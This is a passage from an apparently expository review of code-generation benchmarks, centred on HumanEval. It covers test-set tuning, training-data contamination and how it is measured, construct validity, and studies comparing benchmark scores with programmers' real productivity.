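A small benchmark also has few problems to spare. Setting aside 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems for development would raise the standard error of an 85% score from 2.8 to 3.3 points. The 50 problems wouldn't be much use for choosing between similar prompts, because a score on them would have a standard error of 5 points. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, harnesses developed on 25 or 50 tasks did worse on DeepSWE than the original harness, while those developed on 75 or 100 did better, but these differences are small enough to be chance.

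Splitting is more practical for larger benchmarks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a search that used a random 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and kept the other 450 for the final score. For HumanEval, it makes more sense to develop on other problems, such as MBPP's 90 validation problems. Researchers who tune on HumanEval anyway can at least report how many versions they tried, so that readers can estimate how much of an improvement may be luck.

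## Test problems that appear in training data

A researcher who never tunes anything on HumanEval may still be testing a model that saw its problems in training. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and companies train their models on huge amounts of text and code from the web. If a model has memorized a share *c* of the problems, and would otherwise solve a share *a* of them, its expected score is

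*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

Memorizing the same share of test problems raises a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's. With 20% of the problems memorized, a model that would otherwise score 30% gets 44%, while one that would otherwise score 95% gets 96%.

### How the problems get in

The simplest way for test problems to enter training data is direct copying. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the text of every HumanEval problem. Each problem appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often because people had copied the whole dataset. Anyone who collects Python code from GitHub without a filter will almost certainly collect HumanEval too. Dai and colleagues estimated that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems were also online.

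Researchers can also leak problems by running the test. When they evaluate a company's model over the internet, they send the company the problems, and it may later train on a sample of its users' requests.

Synthetic data, which consists of exercises and solutions that another language model wrote, is a less obvious source of test problems. A popular set called evol-instruct has about 110,000 requests. HumanEval includes a function called `x_or_y`, which returns x if a number is prime and y otherwise. Matton and colleagues found a request in evol-instruct with the same function name and the same two examples, but the description was reworded and moved into a C++ comment. Another request repeats HumanEval's problem about piling up stones and adds an extra input.

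A training problem can resemble a test problem without being copied from it. Matton and colleagues point out that there are only so many short, self-contained exercises, so a large synthetic set may cover most of them. *ReMaRL* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell copying from coincidence. It reports a near-duplicate of HumanEval's problem 117 in KodCode, a synthetic training set. It sets aside 156 suspicious problems in all, but warns that these include common elementary exercises and aren't all leaks.

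### Why text matching misses rewritten code

A standard filter removes any training file that shares 13 consecutive tokens with a test problem. The reference solution to HumanEval's problem 42, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, has only 12 tokens if each name, number and symbol counts as one, so a filter that compared only that line would miss even an exact copy. In longer solutions, renaming a variable means that any sequence containing it no longer matches.

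The same filter also removes files that were not copied from a test problem but happen to share common code with one. *CIDR* checked 404,720 files of industrial code against HumanEval, MBPP and their translations, and removed 907. Of these, 380 matched the PHP translation of a single MBPP problem, because its solution splits a list in a common way.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same task as an MBPP problem, or a more general one. For instance, MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data has one that does this by a different method. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem. All the filters they tried, including those from several recent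 model releases, together caught 0.57% of the pairs of MBPP problems and equivalents.

A language model judged which pairs were equivalent. In a check against human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs. With 100 candidates per problem, that error rate alone could produce a false match for nearly every problem. But the model accepted about 40% of the closest MBPP candidates, and a second model rechecked them, so most of the matches are probably real.

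It is debatable whether an ordinary exercise in flattening lists should count as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on half of a set of MBPP problems, using either exact copies or newly written equivalents, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Extra training | MBPP, half used | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
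| Equivalent problems | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar but not equivalent problems | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies of test problems in the training data mostly improved results on the copied problems, as expected from memorization. Equivalent problems also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, which looks more like the effect of ordinary practice at short Python exercises. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

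### Searching The Pile and The Stack

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training sets, The Pile and The Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They slid a window the length of each solution through the files and counted the single-character edits needed to turn the text in the window into the solution. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' code that compares structure and ignores names. The final similarity score, from 0 to 100, was the higher of the edit-based score and the Dolos score.

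The text and structure measures detect different kinds of matches. One copy had almost every line commented out, so it scored 91 on text and 0 on structure. A function with different names scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

Riddell and colleagues counted a problem as seen if its best match scored 100. By that rule, The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval (20 problems) and 3.6% of MBPP. The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval (31 problems) and 20.8% of MBPP, even though it had already gone through a text filter for both benchmarks.

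These figures could be too high, because a matching program may not solve the same problem. One MBPP solution counts the positive numbers in a list, and its "perfect" match counts the numbers that are zero or below. The figures could also be too low, because the search covered only part of each training set and only one solution per problem.

All three models did worse on HumanEval once Riddell and colleagues removed the matched problems:

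| Model | Training set | All problems | Matched problems removed | Matched problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | The Stack | 30.5% | 22.6% | 64.5% |
| CodeGen-NL | The Pile | 14.6% | 8.3% | 60.0% |
| Pythia | The Pile | 9.8% | 4.2% | 50.0% |

The matched problems may simply have been easier. A function for the greatest common divisor is easy to write and likely to appear in public code even if nobody copied it from HumanEval.

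The Stack contained matches for 104 MBPP problems, only two of which also had matches in The Pile. StarCoderBase, which trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which trained on The Pile and not The Stack, solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all the MBPP problems. The 104 problems were evidently not easier for CodeGen-NL, so StarCoderBase's advantage on them probably came from its training data.

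The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems found in The Pile were also in The Stack. All three models were trained on most of the same problems, so none can serve as a comparison. The drop from 30.5% to 22.6% therefore can't be attributed to memorization alone.

Looser matches don't seem to have helped. Riddell and colleagues' results at different thresholds imply that StarCoderBase solved 20 of the 31 HumanEval problems with a perfect match, 15 of the 34 with an imperfect match scoring above 90, only 3 of the 39 with a score between 80 and 90, and 12 of the 60 with no match above 80.

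Siddiq and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from Riddell and colleagues about The Stack, but their evidence is weak. They had models write 20 programs per HumanEval problem and compared them with the reference solutions using a clone detector. StarCoder produced almost no copies, so they concluded that HumanEval had not contaminated it. But StarCoder had a pass@1 of only 3.5% in their setup, compared with 34.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so it wrote few correct programs that could have matched. The detector also needs at least five lines of code, and some reference solutions are shorter.

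### A new benchmark as a comparison

Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere wrote a new benchmark called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), which has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. The problem writers all had competitive programming experience. They could invent problems from scratch or take inspiration from textbooks that weren't freely available online, but they couldn't copy from the web or use a language model. Reviewers checked that each problem was original, hard, unambiguous and not easy to find by searching, and rejected about a third of them.

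The writers also had to produce problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve. This makes LBPP difficult by design.

Matton and colleagues first used LBPP to test the effect of synthetic data. Adding evol-instruct to the training data of one of Cohere's models raised its HumanEval score by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, but left its LBPP score unchanged. This could happen if evol-instruct contains versions of HumanEval's problems. It could also happen if training on easy exercises helps only with easy problems, since LBPP has few of those.

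MBPP is a better comparison because it is about as easy as HumanEval. But the difference between a 9-point gain on HumanEval's 164 problems and a 2-point gain on MBPP's 500 is less than two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. The experiment therefore suggests contamination but does not prove it.

They then ran 28 models on LBPP and reported that leading models did "up to 43%" worse than on HumanEval. The results table shows that the 43% is in percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 77% to 34%, a drop of 43 points, or 56% of its original score. Three other models also fell by 43 points.

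Even a model that had never seen HumanEval would do much worse on problems chosen because a strong model failed them, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of contamination. Nobody knows how much of the drop comes from the problems' difficulty, because Matton and colleagues had no equally difficult set that the models had seen.

Comparing models that had the same HumanEval score is more informative, since LBPP's difficulty affects them all:

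| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 67% | 49% |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 48% | 40% |

Codestral did worse than the other two models on both of the other benchmarks, including the easy one. Its HumanEval score probably makes it look better than it is. Contamination could be the reason, but so could choosing model versions by their HumanEval scores, or an MBPP prompt that suited Codestral badly.

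Matton and colleagues released LBPP publicly and expected it to leak eventually. Researchers still use it as an uncontaminated test set. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), a study of test generation, used it partly to avoid contamination, but one of the models tested was GPT-5 Mini, released a year after LBPP.

### Whether contamination changes rankings

Riddell and colleagues found that removing matched problems didn't change how their models ranked. Matton and colleagues found that models ranked differently on LBPP than on HumanEval, and contrasted this with the earlier result.

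The two results are compatible. Riddell and colleagues' main comparison had only three models, with scores far enough apart that the order was unlikely to change. Two of the models had trained on the same data, so the same problems were excluded from both models' scores. Riddell and colleagues say that a general conclusion might need more models.

Matton and colleagues switched to a different benchmark, which also changed the difficulty, instead of removing leaked problems from HumanEval. Some models also scored so closely that their order was largely luck. Claude 3 Haiku had one of the biggest falls, from 8th to 14th, but only 4 points, or about seven problems, separated those places on HumanEval. Across all 28 models, scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated.

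Contamination can change a ranking if one model's training data contains far more of the test problems than the other models' data. Neither paper measured how often that happens.

### Private, dated and rewritten problems

The most direct remedy is to keep a benchmark private, as MHPP does. OpenAI also recommends privately written tests. For public ones, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that help developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Distributing a benchmark through a DOI, a permanent link, doesn't protect it, contrary to CodeEval's claim, because anyone who downloads the problems can repost them.

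Outsiders can't inspect the problems in a private test set. Researchers found HumanEval's faulty reference solutions because the files were public. Matton and colleagues decided against a hidden set partly for this reason. A private set also stops being fully private once someone uses it to test a company's model over the internet, unless the company agrees not to keep the requests.

Another approach is to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each.

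Publication dates also help to detect contamination. DeepSeek's scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o's on those published after October 2023, and Codestral's on those published after January 2024. If the contests had become harder, all three models' scores should have dropped at the same time. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, each monthly score has a standard error of around 12 points, so the exact dates of the drops are less certain than the general pattern.

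Selecting problems by date makes models harder to compare, because older and newer models may be tested on different problems. Restricting LiveCodeBench to problems from September 2023 onward cut it from 511 problems to 349, which raises the standard error of a 50% score from 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. LiveBench, a broader benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of leading results. LiveBench scores from more than six months apart may therefore be based on entirely different questions.

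The need for a steady supply of new problems also limits what kinds a dated benchmark can contain. LiveCodeBench has only contest problems, and Jain and colleagues left out those that had images, had several correct answers or seemed too hard. Its scores are therefore little evidence of how well a model writes database code or repairs an old program. Contest writers also reuse familiar methods, so a new problem may not require a new idea.

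The third option is to change existing problems. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. For example, a task might now require lowercase filenames. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Rewriting problems keeps roughly the original mix of tasks, so an unrepresentative set stays unrepresentative. It can also make problems harder by accident, so without a model known not to have seen the originals, nobody can tell how much of these drops in score came from memorization. Once the new versions are public, they can also end up in training data.

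### Contamination in current models

Qin and colleagues made the clearest recent measurement for HumanEval in November 2026. They tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave the model three solved examples and one HumanEval problem in each prompt, and let it keep writing after it had answered.

Some models went on to write out other HumanEval problems. After problem 66, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions and even the original misspelling "examble". Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and reference solution, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. They then recalculated the score with every leaked problem marked wrong. The last column, worked out from their figures, leaves the leaked problems out instead:

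| Base model | Problems leaked | HumanEval score | Leaked problems marked wrong | Leaked problems left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 problems left) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | about 98% (43 left) |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | about 89% (153 left) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | about 75% (149 left) |

Marking leaked problems wrong reverses the ranking of the top two and bottom two models, while leaving them out doesn't change it. Neither method gives the score a model would have had without the leak. Marking the leaked problems wrong assumes the model would have failed all of them, and leaving them out assumes it hadn't seen the others, which is implausible for a model that can recite 158 of the 164. HumanEval scores for ERNIE and MiMo now provide almost no evidence of their ability.

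They may still be capable models. ERNIE also scored highest of the four on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark in which Qin and colleagues found no leaked problems.

Even the two cleaner models reproduced the full text of about a fifth of HumanEval's problems, usually without the exact solution. The strict rule misses many problems whose text a model can reproduce. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the problem texts in HumanEval+, which are nearly the same as HumanEval's, but only 6.1% of the problems counted as leaked because Liu and colleagues had rewritten the reference solutions. Across the four models, between 0% and 9.2% of MBPP's problems counted as leaked under the strict rule.

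Problems from newer benchmarks also appear in training data. OpenAI's investigation of SWE-bench Verified found that Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, could write out details of the description and the original fix, including line numbers. *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated cases from the results of ten leading entries on each of two bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on the first and up to 55.9% on the second.

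Some recent sets seem less contaminated. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later stopped recommending that benchmark because of broken problems. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, compared models' successful solutions with the reference solutions. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's solutions shared about half of their added lines with the reference solutions, and GPT-5.4's shared about a third. There was no cluster of near-identical copies. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely, but the models may have seen the solutions and rewritten them.

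Some developers now adjust their own scores for possible memorization. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it looked for signs of memorization in three versions of SWE-bench and left out the affected problems. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, recommends that such reports state what kind of evidence they rely on, what counts as an overlap, and how the model does on comparable problems it hasn't seen. Outsiders can search the training data only for the few models, such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish it.

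## What a score says about a model's capability

Suppose a model solves 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 90%, with one try at each. People use scores like this to support claims that range from nearly certain to very doubtful. Each claim below is stronger than the one above it and needs a further assumption:

| Claim | Further assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved these 148 problems under this set-up | The tests accept only correct programs | ChatGPT's program for problem 58 passed, although it can return a list in the wrong order |
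| It is better at them than a model that scored 80% | Both had an equally suitable set-up, and the gap is too large to be luck | Claude Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 58.0% to 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, depending on the harness |
| It would solve about 90% of similar problems | It hadn't memorized the answers, nobody tuned it on the test, and the new problems are about as hard | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100%, but could recite 96.3% of the problems with their solutions |
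| It can program | Short functions take the same skills as other programming | GPT-4 solved over 80% of HumanEval but 21% of EvoCodeBench, which uses functions from real projects |
| It will help developers | Writing code is what holds them up, and they can use what the model writes | Checking a model's function takes longer than writing it would have |

More problems of the same kind wouldn't help test the last two claims, because even thousands of short-function problems wouldn't include a fault in a large program or a colleague's vague request.

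The claim about similar problems also depends on what "similar" means. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues point out that the problems people care about vary by use. They found that models' results on different problems are correlated, partly because some problems have similar wording and some make models fail in the same way. Accounting for these correlations can change how models rank on major benchmarks. A 90% score therefore carries over only to problems with roughly the same mix of easy and difficult groups.

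### Whether a model can do something and how often it does

One valid success shows that a model can do a task. A program that unscrambles a text correctly on every test did not arise by chance, since almost all random text fails to run. The main things to rule out are a memorized solution and tests that accept wrong programs. Estimating how often the model succeeds takes many more tries and problems.

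Failure proves much less. Codex solved HumanEval's unscrambling problem on 0.5% of tries, so a researcher who ran it once would almost certainly have seen it fail. If *n* independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still, at the usual 95% level, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

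Even a thousand failures only put an upper bound on the success rate for one prompt and one set-up. They may also have nothing to do with the model's ability. When Hu and colleagues corrected the faults in SciCode, the share of steps GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose from 58.2% to 98.3%, so those faults had caused most of its apparent failures.

Models can also fail by putting an answer in the wrong form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its results with those of HELM, an older collection of evaluations that shows models a few solved examples first. On four benchmarks, models given no examples often put their answers in the wrong form, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 with HELM's, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. These averages are rough because only three models were in both collections.

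To show that a model can't write some kind of program, researchers would have to try hard to get the model to succeed, using different prompts, many attempts and suitable tools. A single run of HumanEval with a standard prompt is not nearly enough evidence.

Whether a rare success matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who needs a working function now cares how often the model gets it right. But a success rate of 0.5% could be a serious risk if the user is looking for a security hole, because they can run the model a thousand times and keep any attempt that works.

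### Four kinds of validity

Researchers who want to claim more than that a model solved a particular set of problems need evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe traits such as intelligence or openness directly. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of validity, four of which are especially useful for code benchmarks.

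Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's problems cover all the important aspects of the ability being tested. HumanEval covers short, self-contained Python exercises fairly well but programming as a whole badly, because none of its problems require a model to read a large program, find a fault or write tests. Someone who knows the field can judge this by reading the problems, without running a model.

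A benchmark has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether coding agents can make existing programs faster, so they should rank the agents similarly. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares the eight entries that appear on both leaderboards and reports a rank correlation of 0.452, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The two benchmarks ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of entries differently.

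Part of this disagreement came from scoring. GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's program reaches the reference solution's level, while SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic average, in which very poor results weigh heavily. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule raised the correlation to 0.762 and left 6 disagreements. Scoring the GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule lowered it to 0.238. With only eight entries, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the benchmarks may agree more or less than these figures suggest.

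A benchmark has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If HumanEval ranked models exactly as a history quiz did, its scores would not be evidence of a separate programming ability.

Researchers have to decide which abilities count as the same before they look at correlations between benchmarks. *TestGenEval* (2024) has models write tests for real software and reports only a weak positive correlation between their scores and those on HumanEval. This is a bad result if both benchmarks are supposed to measure programming, but a good one if writing tests is a separate skill.

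A score has predictive validity if it predicts later results in practice. For example, a company could give two teams models with different HumanEval scores and check whether the team with the higher-scoring model finishes its work sooner. This kind of evidence is the most useful to people choosing a model, but it is also the most expensive to collect.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

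Psychologists often test for convergent and discriminant validity with a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* is the list of its hidden abilities (the factors), and *e* is the error specific to each test. *L* contains the loadings, which show how strongly each ability is linked to each test. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor, and nothing else connects them, their scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

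Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles on subjects such as dates, sarcasm and formal logic. Models that did well on one part tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by number of parameters.

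In earlier studies of this kind, one factor explained most of the differences between models, and some researchers took it to be a general ability. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model" that lets a language model's size influence its abilities. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores can't rise above 100% and rarely fall below the level of guessing.

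The table gives each factor's share of the variation that the factors explain:

| Version | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% | small |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor had already split up when Kearns introduced the curve (the middle row of the table), and adding size afterwards changed almost nothing. This suggests a different explanation from Kearns's, which is that the factor was a proxy for size and that including size shows it to be illusory.

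The three remaining factors are plausible. One loads mainly on counting and simple parsing, another on sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on tracking changes over several steps. But Kearns chose these descriptions after seeing the loadings and didn't test them on new data.

Kearns also used the factors to predict scores on parts of the benchmark that the model hadn't used. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the improvement came from one part, on temporal sequences.

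All 19 parts are multiple choice, and none involves writing code. The thesis therefore doesn't test whether code benchmarks measure a distinct programming ability, though its method could. That would require results from many models on several code benchmarks and several unrelated ones.

Desai and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether benchmarks measure separate abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Their predictions of individual answers were hardly better when they assumed separate reasoning and knowledge abilities than when they assumed one shared ability.

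Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings of models, even when they were meant to measure different things. On reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings better than a shared subject did.

Coding was not one of their groups. But if researchers can't clearly separate knowledge from reasoning, a high rank on HumanEval may partly mean that a model is good at most things. Desai and colleagues note that this general ability could explain many of their correlations, and that they didn't correct for it.

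### High correlations and close rivals

When two benchmarks correlate across models that differ greatly in strength, the correlation is a poor guide to how well one predicts the other among models of similar strength. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability well among schoolchildren of all ages, because both increase with age, but it is almost useless among children in the same class.

Suppose two benchmarks each measure a model's ability with an independent error of 3 points. The correlation between their scores is then

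*s*² / (*s*² + 3²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the models' true abilities. If the models range from very weak to very strong, with an *s* of 20 points, the correlation is 0.98. If they are close rivals, with an *s* of 2 points, it is 0.31. The benchmarks are equally accurate in both cases. Two rivals with a true gap of 2 points would come out in the same order on both benchmarks only 57% of the time, barely more often than by coin toss.

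Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed results from more than 40 benchmarks, including HumanEval, and over 200 models. Benchmarks agreed much less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models picked at random, and they almost never agreed on the top three. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least ten models and reporting agreement on closely ranked models separately.

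The choice of models can also make two abilities look unrelated. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) compares five models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on DebugBench, a test of repairing faulty code, and reports "no definite connection". Four of the five models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. All five scored between 67% and 81% on HumanEval, and so few models with such similar scores could hardly show whether the two abilities are related.

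A strong overall correlation can also hide exceptions. Jain and colleagues found correlations above 0.88 between the four kinds of task in LiveCodeBench. Yet when they compared LiveCodeBench with HumanEval+, one cluster of models did well only on HumanEval+. They suspected these models were overfitted to HumanEval-style problems. The HumanEval+ scores would have misled someone choosing one of those models, however closely the two benchmarks agreed overall.

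### Problems taken from real requests

Several groups have built benchmarks from people's requests to coding assistants, which allow a more direct test of whether models that score well on HumanEval also do well on such requests. *NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has 201 Python and 201 Java problems drawn from questions that users put to CodeGeeX, an online programming assistant. One problem is to write a program that extracts certain parts of a file in XML, a common format for structured data.

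In their results, models with almost the same HumanEval score often did very differently on these problems:

| Model | HumanEval | NaturalCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4 | 80.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 65.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 52.4% | 32.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 21.8% |

The scores come from the benchmark's 262 private problems, so their standard errors are about 3 points and chance can't easily explain gaps of 10 to 17 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had optimised too narrowly for HumanEval or paid too little attention to practical programming.

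GPT-4 may have had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues used it to draft the reference solutions and tests, which programmers then corrected. That wouldn't explain why Qwen beat CodeLlama, but size might. Qwen has about three times as many parameters, and a larger model may cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected requests through an extension for a popular code editor. Programmers highlighted part of their own code and typed an instruction, sometimes just "fix this" or a pasted error message. The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the resulting problems. Leaving out context such as the highlighted code or the cursor's position could change success rates by up to 11%.

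Scores on EDIT-Bench correlated only weakly with scores on Aider's polyglot benchmark, which also tests code editing but uses programming exercises. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that real requests are difficult in different ways from exercises. Aider had kept only exercises that most leading models failed, which could also weaken the correlation.

Even these benchmarks leave out most real requests. Zhang and colleagues discarded over 80% of the questions they started with, including any without a single definite answer. Chi and colleagues began with 2,672 edits that users had accepted and ended with 109 different problems, about 4%, then translated these to make 540. They removed trivial and stylistic edits as well as those they couldn't test. The 109 problems are therefore better evidence about testable requests than about requests in general.

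The discarded requests may be the ones for which benchmark scores are most misleading. *RealSWE* showed that real requests usually contain much less information than benchmark problems. A model that asks a sensible question when a request is unclear could be very useful, but asking would not raise its score on this kind of benchmark.

Sets of problems that all look relevant to a particular use can still rank models differently. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches existing benchmarks for such problems. Different sets ranked the models in much the same order for some uses, but the order was partly reversed for others.

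### A study of programmers at work

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model makes people more productive. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The RealHumanEval* with 243 participants, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible in an online editor. Some worked without a model, some had one that suggested code as they typed, and some had one they could chat with.

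The 17 tasks included solving algorithmic problems from HumanEval, rearranging data tables, and changing existing code. The models didn't have access to the task unless the participant described it, much as an assistant at work doesn't have access to a programmer's unstated intentions.

Participants without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table gives the change for those who had one, with the chat and autocomplete groups combined:

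| Model | Change in time per task | p |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | 0.10 |

No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. The GPT-4o group is harder to compare with the others because Mozannar and colleagues added it later and did not assign people to it at random.

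Users of models with higher HumanEval scores tended to work faster, but not in proportion to the scores. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher in relative terms than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that after a certain point, further benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit.

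That may be true, but the study is too small to establish it. The 95% interval for the first gain in speed runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from −11.2% to 24.6%. Each step could have made people 15% faster. A strictly proportional relationship also fits these intervals, since a gain of 2.8% for the first step would imply about 12.5% for the second.

The models seemed to help least with algorithmic problems, the kind on which benchmark scores are based. Participants with a model took 11.4% longer on these problems than participants without one, but 26.3% less time on the data tasks and 17.1% less on changes to existing code. This may be because students have had plenty of practice at short exercises and can solve them quickly themselves.

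In this study, the share of suggestions that people accepted was a poor measure of usefulness, though companies may be tempted to use it because it is easy to record. Participants accepted 5% of CodeLlama 34B's suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama 7B's, although those with the larger model worked faster. They also rated the larger model less helpful. Its chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and many people complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Counting how much accepted code remained a minute later gave a result closer to the one for speed.

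All these models are now obsolete, and none of the tasks took more than about 20 minutes. Coding agents in 2026 can work on a whole project alone, so the time a developer saves depends much more on how long it takes to check the result. The study is still a useful example of how to test predictive validity, because it varied the model and measured people's work instead of asking for their opinions.

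### The case against general claims

A more basic objection is that no finite set of problems can measure a general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

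Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" share a flaw, which is that they use a limited dataset, chosen by particular people, to measure an ability that has no such limits. For GLUE, a set of language tasks, researchers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of their colleagues, then filtered them for practical matters such as licences and file formats. No theory of what understanding a language involves guided the choice, so success on these tasks doesn't show that a model understands language.

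Adding more tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because no set of tasks can cover everything. Raji and colleagues also think that general claims do harm. Researchers pursue higher scores and neglect other questions, and companies present the scores as evidence that a product will work. In 2021, for instance, Microsoft described a model's success on SuperGLUE as an important milestone "toward general AI".

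Raji and colleagues take their examples from images and language, but their argument also fits HumanEval, whose makers named no target population. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, treats their paper as a central reference. Raji and colleagues still support benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks, alongside other methods such as analysing a model's errors.

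The best argument for simple benchmarks is that their scores have tracked broad progress fairly well. The leading models of 2026 solve far more of HumanEval than Codex did, and they can also repair faults in large projects. Most people would accept that the rise in scores is at least partly related to this wider improvement.

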